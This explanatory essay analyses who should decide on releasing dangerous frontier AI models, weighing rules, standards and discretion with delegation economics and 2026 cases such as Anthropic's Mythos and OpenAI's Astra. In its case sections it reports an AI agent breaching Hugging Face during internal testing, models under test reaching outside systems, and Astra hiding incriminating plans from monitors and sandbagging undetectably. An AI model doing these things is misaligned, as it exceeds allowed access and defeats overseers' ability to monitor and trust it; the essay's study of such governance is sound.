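# Dangerous AI capabilities: should the law or the developer decide what may be released?

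## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build these models and must decide who may use each one they finish. This was an ordinary product decision until models began to acquire high-risk capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or escaping the developer's control. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the episode led a White House that had opposed AI regulation to consider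 reviewing models before release.

The argument since then has been about how much of the decision a legislature should fix in advance, and whether the company, an auditor, an official or a court should judge the rest.

### One model, from test to release

When a company has just trained a model with strong hacking ability, its staff first have to find out how strong it is. They give the model practice networks to break into and software with hidden flaws, and see how far it gets. The result depends partly on the tester, because one who gives up early will report that the model is weaker than it is. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, refers to the "art" of drawing out a new model's capabilities. It says the field still had to develop tests that rely as little as possible on the evaluator's judgement.

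In the United States, the company generally chooses these tests and interprets the results, and outsiders take part by agreement. CSIS reports that by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI can therefore assess the facts for itself, but no statute lets it forbid a release based on that assessment.

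Next the company compares the results with a capability threshold, the stated level at which a high-risk capability calls for further safeguards or a halt. Suppose the threshold for hacking is that the model can break into well-defended systems without expert help. The company wrote that threshold, probably in its safety framework (a developer's document setting out its thresholds, tests and safeguards), and also decides which systems count as well defended. Its chief executive or board can overrule the staff who make the comparison, but hardly anyone outside the company can.

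A compute threshold, by contrast, determines whether a law's duties apply at all. It is set as an amount of computation used in training, often 10^26 operations. It is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before anyone knows what the model can do. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, nothing in the research literature ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic risk. Supporters of S.B. 1047, a Californian bill that used the figure, meant it as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. The proxy soon became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

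Even counting the computation used in training requires decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that crashed and had to restart from an earlier point. A legislature can answer such questions, but it has to keep answering them as training methods change.

If the imagined model is over the capability threshold, the company must choose safeguards. It can train the model to refuse malicious requests, check the identity of customers, restrict fine-tuning (further training by a customer), and watch for misuse after release. Someone has to judge whether all this is enough, and a test score helps least with that judgment. Because an attacker can keep trying, a safeguard that blocks nearly every malicious request may be ample for a model that writes mediocre phishing emails but far too weak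 for one that can disable a hospital network.

Then comes the choice itself. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a scale with four levels:

- With no severe risk in sight, the developer releases the model without special restrictions.
- Where testing finds no severe risk but leaves real uncertainty, the developer releases it under close monitoring, for perhaps twelve months.
- Where some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer confines the model to the safe ones by means of strong safeguards.
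- Where it cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

The hacking model probably belongs on the third level. Its ability to find flaws helps the engineers who repair them as well as attackers, so the company might give access only to selected security teams. Competitors' products matter too, because Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly adds to what people could do without it. Careful people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to release the model.

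Deployment means making a model available to others, either to everyone or to a chosen few. A company that decides not to deploy a model may still use it internally, which carries its own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

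Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

Until 2026 the company that developed a model usually made the final decision about its release. In June of that year the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after the administration had agreed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes officials as dictating which companies could use new models, but OpenAI said it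 had limited the launch at the government's request.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish between two kinds of legal command, rules and standards. The content of a rule, such as a numerical limit, is settled before a case arises, while the content of a standard is settled case by case. S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, contained both. The figure of 10^26 operations was a rule that determined which models the bill covered. The duty of those models' developers to take "reasonable care" against mass casualties or very large damage was a standard, which a court would have had to apply to the facts.

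Discretion is authority to choose among several lawful options by one's own judgement. People often confuse it with a standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, because both leave room for judgement. A court can later hold a developer under that duty liable for choosing wrongly, whereas a developer with discretion over release breaks no release law whichever way it decides. It may still face an ordinary claim for damages if someone is harmed.

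A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model, comparable to the approval a medicine needs before sale, from a licence to develop one, which they compare to the special certificate that American law requires for experimental aircraft. Licensing authorities can have very different amounts of discretion. One might have to approve every model that passes a fixed list of tests, while another might be free to refuse any model its officials distrust.

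### Three questions that people run together

Debates about "regulation" and "self-regulation" tend to treat three questions as one: whether the criterion was written down in advance, whether it is legally binding, and whether the decider is public or private. People usually picture regulation as a written, binding criterion applied by a public authority, and self-regulation as having none of these features. Several existing arrangements fit neither picture.

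A private company writes its safety framework in advance and applies it itself. The framework is not legally binding unless a statute makes it so. In the June action against Anthropic, by contrast, a public authority made a binding order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised that order as arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Someone who favours government control over releases could still object to the order, because the objection is to the missing criterion. In Illinois, a statute will require developers to undergo independent audits, so private auditors will judge whether developers comply with the law.

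The federal review of new models is harder to classify. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework and stated explicitly that it did not create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Yet the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that developers now need approval in practice, because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that seldom shares the Center's politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

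The evidence for this reading is good but indirect. OpenAI did wait for clearance, but no outsider can show what it would have done without Anthropic's example. Outsiders also cannot check the criterion. The government had still not published its framework in mid-October, and in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's critique, noted that even the range of models the framework covers was unknown.

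### The range of positions

Proposals for who should decide run from the developer's own judgement to a ban in statute.

| Position | Who writes the criterion | Who judges the model against it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's judgement alone | Nobody, in advance | The developer | A company with no published framework |
| Published safety framework | The developer | The developer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
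| Legal duty to follow one's own framework | The developer | The developer, with a public authority able to act on a breach | California's S.B. 53 |
| Legal standard of adequacy | The legislature, in general terms | A court or regulator, usually afterwards | The "reasonable care" duty in S.B. 1047 (vetoed) |
| Licence | The legislature or an agency | A public authority, before release | The MONITOR Act (a bill in Congress) |
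| Statutory ban on named capabilities | The legislature, in specific terms | A regulator or court | The EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent |

The biggest step in the table is probably from the third row to the fourth. A developer that only has to follow its own framework can get into trouble for breaking a promise, but hardly for promising too little. Under a standard of adequacy, somebody else can say the promise was too weak.

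The EU ban in the last row has applied since 2 December 2026. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the capability alone does not trigger it. A provider breaks the law if it intends the system for such images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For a general-purpose image tool, the ban therefore contains a standard, and someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

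### Where the United States and the European Union stand

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. According to *United States*, a late-November survey by the lawyer Tam, the federal measures are voluntary and the bills in Congress have not yet become law. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

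Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. At a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Democrats take control of both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they will not have the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry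 and resisted anything that might slow it down, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), so a strong bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding statute, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer does not need a licence to release a model there, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The formal power to overrule a developer is therefore clearer in the EU than in the United States. However, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU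 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably have to rely heavily on the developers' own tests.

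## When does a fixed rule do better than discretion?

A unit of 36 people can write detailed instructions for developers in advance or judge each model as it arrives, but it would struggle to do both well. Legal economists argue that whether writing instructions in advance is worth the effort depends on how often the same question comes up.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

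Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when it is cheapest to work out what the law requires. For a rule, lawmakers collect evidence, argue over a figure and write it down once. For a standard, each developer pays lawyers to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and if a dispute follows, the court has to work it out again for that case. So a rule costs more to write but less to apply, and it saves money overall if enough similar cases follow.

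Suppose, for illustration, that a rule about hacking ability costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each release, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. After n releases, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 20 + 5n, so the totals are equal at 20 releases. By the fortieth release, the rule has cost 140 and the standard 220.

Now suppose a change in training methods makes the rule useless after 12 releases. By then the rule has cost 112 and the standard 80. If lawmakers write a new rule that lasts another 12 releases, the totals rise to 224 for the two rules and 140 for the standard, which didn't need rewriting. OpenAI's o1-mini fell below the compute threshold in S.B. 1047, which suggests that rules about frontier models can become outdated quickly.

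A fixed rule takes work to write, and that work is easier to justify when the rule will apply to many similar cases. Speed limits meet this condition because millions of drivers face the same road. Frontier releases are few, and each differs from the last. Within AI law, the best candidates for rules are therefore probably routine duties, such as what a developer must report after an incident and how many days it has to do so, because these come up more often and vary less than release decisions.

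Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This matters less for a company with a large legal department than for a small firm, but it still matters, because a court that explains the standard only after a mass-casualty attack has done so too late to prevent it.

A rule fixed in advance need not be crude, though rules are often criticized for catching harmless cases and missing dangerous ones. This criticism confuses how finely a law distinguishes between cases with when it does so, which Kaplow (2012) separates in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A legislature can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. The threshold of 10^26 operations was both crude and set in advance. A rule that combined compute with several test results would have been less crude, but it would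 have taken more work to write and probably more to keep current.

### Leaving the choice to a developer that knows more

The cost argument leaves out motive. A developer that applies a standard to its own model may know far more than the lawmaker and also want something different. Economists call this a problem of delegation between a principal (here the lawmaker) and a better informed agent (the developer). Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) restates his result and much of the work that followed.

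In the simplest version, each AI model has a breadth of release, x, that is best for the public. A value of 0 means keeping the model inside the company, and 1 is the widest release that would ever be right. The developer knows x. The lawmaker knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and x, so a mistake of 0.4 causes four times the loss of a mistake of 0.2. The developer earns money from wide release while other people bear much of the harm, so it prefers x + b, where b is its bias. Its preferred release can exceed 1, for example when it wants to remove safeguards that every model should have.

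Under a fixed rule, the lawmaker orders the same breadth of release for every model. The best single breadth is 1/2, the middle of a band of width 1, and the average squared distance from that point across the band is 1/12, or about 0.083.

**Full discretion.** The developer always chooses x + b. It is always wrong by b, so the loss is b².

The lawmaker can forbid any release wider than a ceiling c and leave everything below it to the developer. The ceiling affects only models with x + b above c, which are those with x between c − b and 1. The developer releases all of these at c, so c should be the midpoint of that range: c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

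For models with x below 1 − 2b, this ceiling changes nothing and the loss is still b². The rest make up a share 2b of all models, and they all go out at the middle of a band of width 2b. Their average loss is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Adding the two groups gives

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. When b equals 1/2, the ceiling is also 1/2 and the developer always chooses the ceiling, so the outcome is the same as under the fixed rule.

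| Arrangement | Average loss | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | b² | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion under a ceiling of 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.029 | 0.075 |

If b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8. The developer releases a model that should go out at 0.3 at 0.5, with or without the ceiling. A model that should go out at 0.7 would go out at 0.9 under full discretion, but the ceiling lowers this to 0.8, which halves the error. When x is 1, the developer would overshoot by 0.2 without the ceiling and undershoots by 0.2 with it, so the error is the same size. The ceiling therefore never produces a larger error than full discretion, and it reduces the error for nearly all the models it affects. The fixed rule does worse because it uses none of the developer's knowledge.

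Full discretion does better than the fixed rule only when the bias, b, is below about 0.29. At b = 0.4, full discretion is nearly twice as bad as the fixed rule, and the best ceiling is so low that the developer has a free choice only for models with x below 0.2.

Holmström showed that a ceiling is the best possible restriction on the agent's choices in this setting. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a continuous range of permitted choices remains best in a much wider class of problems, provided that the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They applied the analysis to legislative rules. But Ball and Gao describe a version in which the agent's bias changes sharply from one case to the next, and the principal does better to offer exactly two options.

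If the lawmaker keeps the decision and asks the developer what it knows, much of the information is lost because the developer has a reason to exaggerate. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of such conversations, a developer with b = 0.2 can credibly report only whether x is below or above 0.1. The lawmaker then picks the middle of the reported range, either 0.05 or 0.55. A developer whose x is exactly 0.1 would like 0.3, which is halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.061, which is worse than under full discretion. At b = 0.4 the developer can't credibly report anything, and the lawmaker falls back on the fixed rule.

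*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to hand a decision to an agent than to ask the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. I would not apply this finding directly to licensing, even though it seems to count against licensing.

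The principal in Dessein's model learns about the case only from the agent, whereas an official who can test an AI system has a separate source of information. The conflict of interest may also be extreme when a launch is worth billions to the company and any harm would be to strangers.

All these calculations assume that the developer already knows x. In practice it has to test to find out, which costs money and delays the launch. Ball and Gao study an agent that decides how much information to gather. Discretion gives the agent a reason to gather it, because information is worth little to someone who cannot act on it. When the agent's bias is small, their best arrangement sets a ceiling on its choices and also forbids those close to what it would choose without information. For AI, the law might allow a narrow trial or a wide launch but forbid the middling launch that a company would choose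 if it had not tested. In their model, though, learning more never hurts the agent. A developer may prefer not to know if a bad test result would trigger expensive legal duties, which is a good argument for simply requiring tests.

### What the model leaves out

The ceiling in the table restrains the wrong models. It affects only those that are nearly safe enough for the widest release, while a very dangerous model that should be released at 0.05 is still released at 0.25. Squared error doesn't reflect this problem because it penalizes a mistake of 0.2 equally everywhere on the scale, whether the release is too wide or too narrow.

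Suppose instead that releasing a model too widely is nine times as bad as releasing it too narrowly by the same distance. With b = 0.2, the best ceiling drops from 0.8 to 0.4. (If the multiple is k, the best ceiling is 1 − b√k, as long as this is at least b.) The loss is 0.168 under that ceiling, 0.188 under the best fixed rule, which is now 0.25, and 0.360 under full discretion. Discretion becomes worthless once b reaches 0.25, compared with 0.5 when the two errors were equally bad. Nine is arbitrary, and for mass deaths perhaps no multiple is adequate, since good decisions about later models cannot undo the harm. But the worse the possible accident, the less discretion a biased developer should have.

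A public test also changes the comparison. If costs are equal again and officials can reliably tell whether x lies in the lower or upper half of the scale, they could order a release of 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper, leaving the developer no choice. The loss would be 0.021 whatever the developer's bias, which is lower than under the single ceiling at b = 0.2. Setting a separate ceiling for each half instead, with discretion below it, would reduce the loss at that bias only to 0.019. A capability threshold is meant to work in roughly this way, and the result suggests that a rule-maker gains more from one trustworthy test than from a cleverly chosen limit. It is unclear whether such tests exist for hacking or biology, given how much the results depend on the tester.

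Lawmakers have biases too. An official who would be blamed for an attack, but not for a medicine that nobody developed, will tend to set the ceiling too low. At b = 0.2 and with equal costs, a ceiling of 0.6 is no better than no ceiling, and a ceiling of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. Lobbying could instead push the ceiling too high. A ceiling of 1.2 would look like regulation but would never constrain a developer with b = 0.2.

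The model includes only one developer, but in reality there are several. Part of a company's bias comes from competition, because it loses customers if it waits and its rivals do not. A limit that applies to all of them removes some of that pressure, so a common rule can probably achieve more than the model suggests, at least among companies subject to the same law. But one ceiling has to fit companies with different biases. With a ceiling of 0.6, the loss falls from 0.160 to 0.075 for a developer with b = 0.4, but rises from 0.010 to 0.027 for a more careful developer with b = 0.1. The trade-off still looks worthwhile, especially because an attacker needs only one careless company.

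### Promises that the promiser can revise

Discretion can fail even when the decision-maker is well informed and wants exactly what the public wants. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which was mainly about economic policy. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people realise that once the houses are up, the government will think them worth protecting, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

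A developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model is easy to make before the model exists, and it reassures the public. By the time a model is dangerous enough for the promise to apply, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch. The managers may sincerely conclude that releasing is now the better course, and at least one developer has revised such a promise. Outsiders can foresee this, so they discount the promise from the start, as do rivals who might have held back in return if they had believed it.

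An agency can threaten to withdraw any model that turns out to be dangerous, but the threat becomes less credible once hospitals and banks depend on the model. A limit that applies before release is more credible because these institutions don't yet depend on the model.

Putting the promise into a statute helps because a company cannot amend a statute on its own, though a legislature can still postpone or repeal it. Ball and Gao mention another remedy, Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to appoint a central banker who cares more about stable prices than the public does. The equivalent here would be a safety official who fears accidents more than most people do. Such an official would be less tempted to give way, but would also tend to set the ceiling too low.

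Reputation can partly substitute for a statute. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a principal who deals with a long series of agents, and find that the best arrangements resemble those organisations already use, including central control and discretion up to a threshold. A government that expects to judge many more models has a reason to honour its own limits today, but a company that believes the next model will decide the race has much less reason to protect its reputation.

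### The cases that no rule settles

The argument from time inconsistency assumes that everyone can tell whether the promiser has kept the promise. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why this is sometimes impossible. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he developed the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this feature of general language its open texture.

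Better drafting can reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Until someone brings an electric toy car to the park, for example, nobody has had to weigh the children's pleasure against other visitors' quiet. Whoever applies the rule must then make that choice, and so exercises discretion whether or not the legislature meant to grant any.

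A rule against "releasing" a model above some threshold would clearly cover a public launch. It might not cover giving access to forty outside contractors, or updating an old model with software tools that give it a new ability to break into networks. The most extreme case of this uncertainty is a danger that nobody foresaw.

Hart thought rules were useful because most cases fall within a rule's settled core, where people can guide themselves without asking an official. But he also thought that in some fields, cases vary so much and so unpredictably that a legislature should set a very general standard and leave an expert body to fill in the details. Frontier AI currently looks like such a field, though perhaps not in all its parts.

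### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to frontier AI. Their "principles" are close to what lawyers call standards. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a duty to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release is closer to a rule. They treat the difference as one of degree and choose a level of detail for each requirement instead of for the law as a whole.

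They suggest that lawmakers ask how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' incentives match the public's. If the answers favour detailed rules, the legislature, a regulator or a standard-setting body has to write them. The choice depends on each body's expertise, how quickly it can revise the rules, whether its own motives are sound, and whether anyone can oversee it.

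Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. The most relevant here is having a safety framework. They concluded that the law should require one and describe its purpose and main parts, but should not yet set the capability thresholds or prescribe the tests. Experts disagreed about which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities, and the companies held most of the expertise and the confidential data. By contrast, they thought the law could already list the kinds of information that developers must report. Kaplow's arithmetic also supports a fixed rule for reporting, since it is the more repetitive task.

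Developers would still be supervised. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers and enough discretion to correct a company's practices, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. A developer might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company would choose its methods, but an official could reject them. The proposal therefore moves much of the discretion from the company to the regulator, so its success depends on the regulator's competence.

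They say openly that the advice depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are changing quickly and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
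- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Incentives do not clearly favor either precise rules or broad principles. A company that puts profit first may abuse a vague principle, but it may also comply with the letter of a precise rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do badly on the one test named in the law. The delegation model more clearly supports tighter limits on a developer whose aims differ more from the regulator's, but it assumes that those limits apply to the behavior the regulator cares about. If a developer can pass the test without making the model safer, tightening the limit will not help much.

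The case for discretion depends on the claim that judging a release is easier than specifying a rule in advance. This is plausible in general, since a person can often tell that a bridge design is unsound without being able to write a building code. For AI, the evidence since 2024 is mixed. CAISI's testing agreements should make official judgements better informed, but the June order against Anthropic had no agreed threshold behind it, so neither the company nor anyone else could check whether officials had judged well. Schuett and colleagues did not recommend official discretion without a published criterion, but a government that adopts only half of their advice could easily end up with it.

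Schuett and colleagues reasoned that companies with millions of customers and very large market values can absorb legal uncertainty. Anthropic did survive the order, but the customers who lost access had no say.

Later proposals have moved some way towards fixed rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to the company instead of the individual model, so lawmakers would not have to classify each new system. Dario Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a rule in the strict sense. A regulator could apply it much more easily than it could judge safety, although someone must still decide whether a new model is "more capable" than the last.

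Schuett and colleagues expect the law to become more rule-based as good practice emerges and regulators gain experience. They note that American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, while AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry. The paper gives no date or test for making the change. Kaplow's argument supplies a rough test, under which a regulator would turn each requirement into a rule once the same question has come up many times and the answer has stopped changing.

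## What have developers done when the choice was theirs?

For now, developers make most decisions about whether to release a model. These decisions have been too rare, and the answers have changed too much, for a regulator to turn them into rules. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models, and they also loosened or superseded some of their earlier promises.

### Why the developer may be the best judge

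On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of the two levels in its safety framework, in an unreleased model called Astra. The test results were only a few days old, and OpenAI published the finding the next day in a post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An agency would have needed its own copy of the model, and its own staff already testing it, to find out as early.

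A developer can also act quickly, because it controls the computers. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). A regulator would first have to learn of the danger and then send an order to the people who run the Control Room.

Tests also become outdated, and a developer can replace them without asking permission. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, because it worried that details of the older ones had entered the training data. A statute that named ExploitBench would have tied the law to a test on which a stronger model could not score higher.

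Anthropic had a similar experience with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which set a three-month testing cycle and fixed details such as how much computation testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced these details with more general requirements in October 2024. The short cycle had pushed staff to test often rather than well, and the company's most accurate tests changed too frequently for the board to approve them in advance.

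The argument for letting developers decide is that they already have the knowledge, speed and ability to revise decisions, and that moving the decision elsewhere loses some of each. The argument doesn't require developers to be unusually virtuous, but in the delegation model it works as long as their bias is small. Past conduct is the best evidence of how small that bias is.

### Mythos: restraint that no threshold required

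When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its concern was the model's ability to find flaws in software. Its policy had no threshold for that. The February text listed four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- helping expert teams to make new and worse ones;
- AI systems with the opportunity to carry out high-stakes sabotage themselves;
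- automating the work of top research teams.

Anthropic described its 2 April changes to the policy's wording as minor. So the policy probably required the company to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but not to withhold the model from the public because it was good at hacking. No US statute required Anthropic to withhold it either.

The decision to restrict Mythos is the best evidence in the record for developer discretion. The policy's written list didn't require the restriction, so the company relied on its own judgement. A regulator with power only to enforce that list would have had no ground to object to a general release. But neither would anyone else, and a different management could have released Mythos to everyone under the same policy. The policy also gave no criterion for ending the restriction, which left that decision to the company's judgement too.

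### OpenAI's Critical level on paper

OpenAI did have a threshold for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also said it expected to update the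 framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's procedure has fixed steps, but nearly all of them require human judgement. Staff run automated tests with scores set in advance as warning signs. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

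The framework puts no number on "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog blog ailabwatch called the 2025 text clearer than the previous version, but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't say how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, and so concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since the promise to halt is quite specific, but it is fair about the decision to release, where the company applies a standard that it wrote and can interpret as it likes.

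### What happened when Astra reached it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models under test had accessed outside companies' systems. OpenAI's incident, the breach of Hugging Face, led to its first pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.) The company kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August.

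These measures took computing power and time. OpenAI now required automated monitoring of all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools, and it estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. In mid-August, many research jobs were still waiting to be moved to more secure systems.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later. Broad release came four weeks after the evening when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

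It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Read strictly, the framework required all development of Astra to stop once the model was Critical, until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Development slowed in August, but OpenAI let smaller-scale work continue under stricter controls. OpenAI could answer that setting those controls met the requirement to specify safeguards, that it allowed only work that complied with them, and that Astra had no official designation until 1 September. That reading is defensible. But because the designation and the clearance came together, OpenAI never publicly had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the halt was meant for.

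OpenAI limited the release by reserving the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers and training the public version to refuse harmful requests. It planned to give more defenders access to those features later. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers, monitoring and account checks to catch requests that the model didn't refuse.

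OpenAI also published findings that did not help its case, which a company that cared only about appearances would probably have left out. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected, though OpenAI stressed that testers had instructed it to do so. OpenAI also stressed that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol on most measures.

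No US statute set the Critical threshold or ordered a pause. At most, California law required the developer to follow its published framework. But the developer made its choice only two months after the government had acted against Anthropic's models.

### The text before and after

OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it had a Critical model, but did not manage to. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite of the company's main security document. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this.

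By late October OpenAI had released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to outside developers. It was half the price of the previous Terra and had the protections built for Astra. OpenAI gave copying invoices into accounting software as an example use. Help Net Security's report on the launch, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), still used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 framework.

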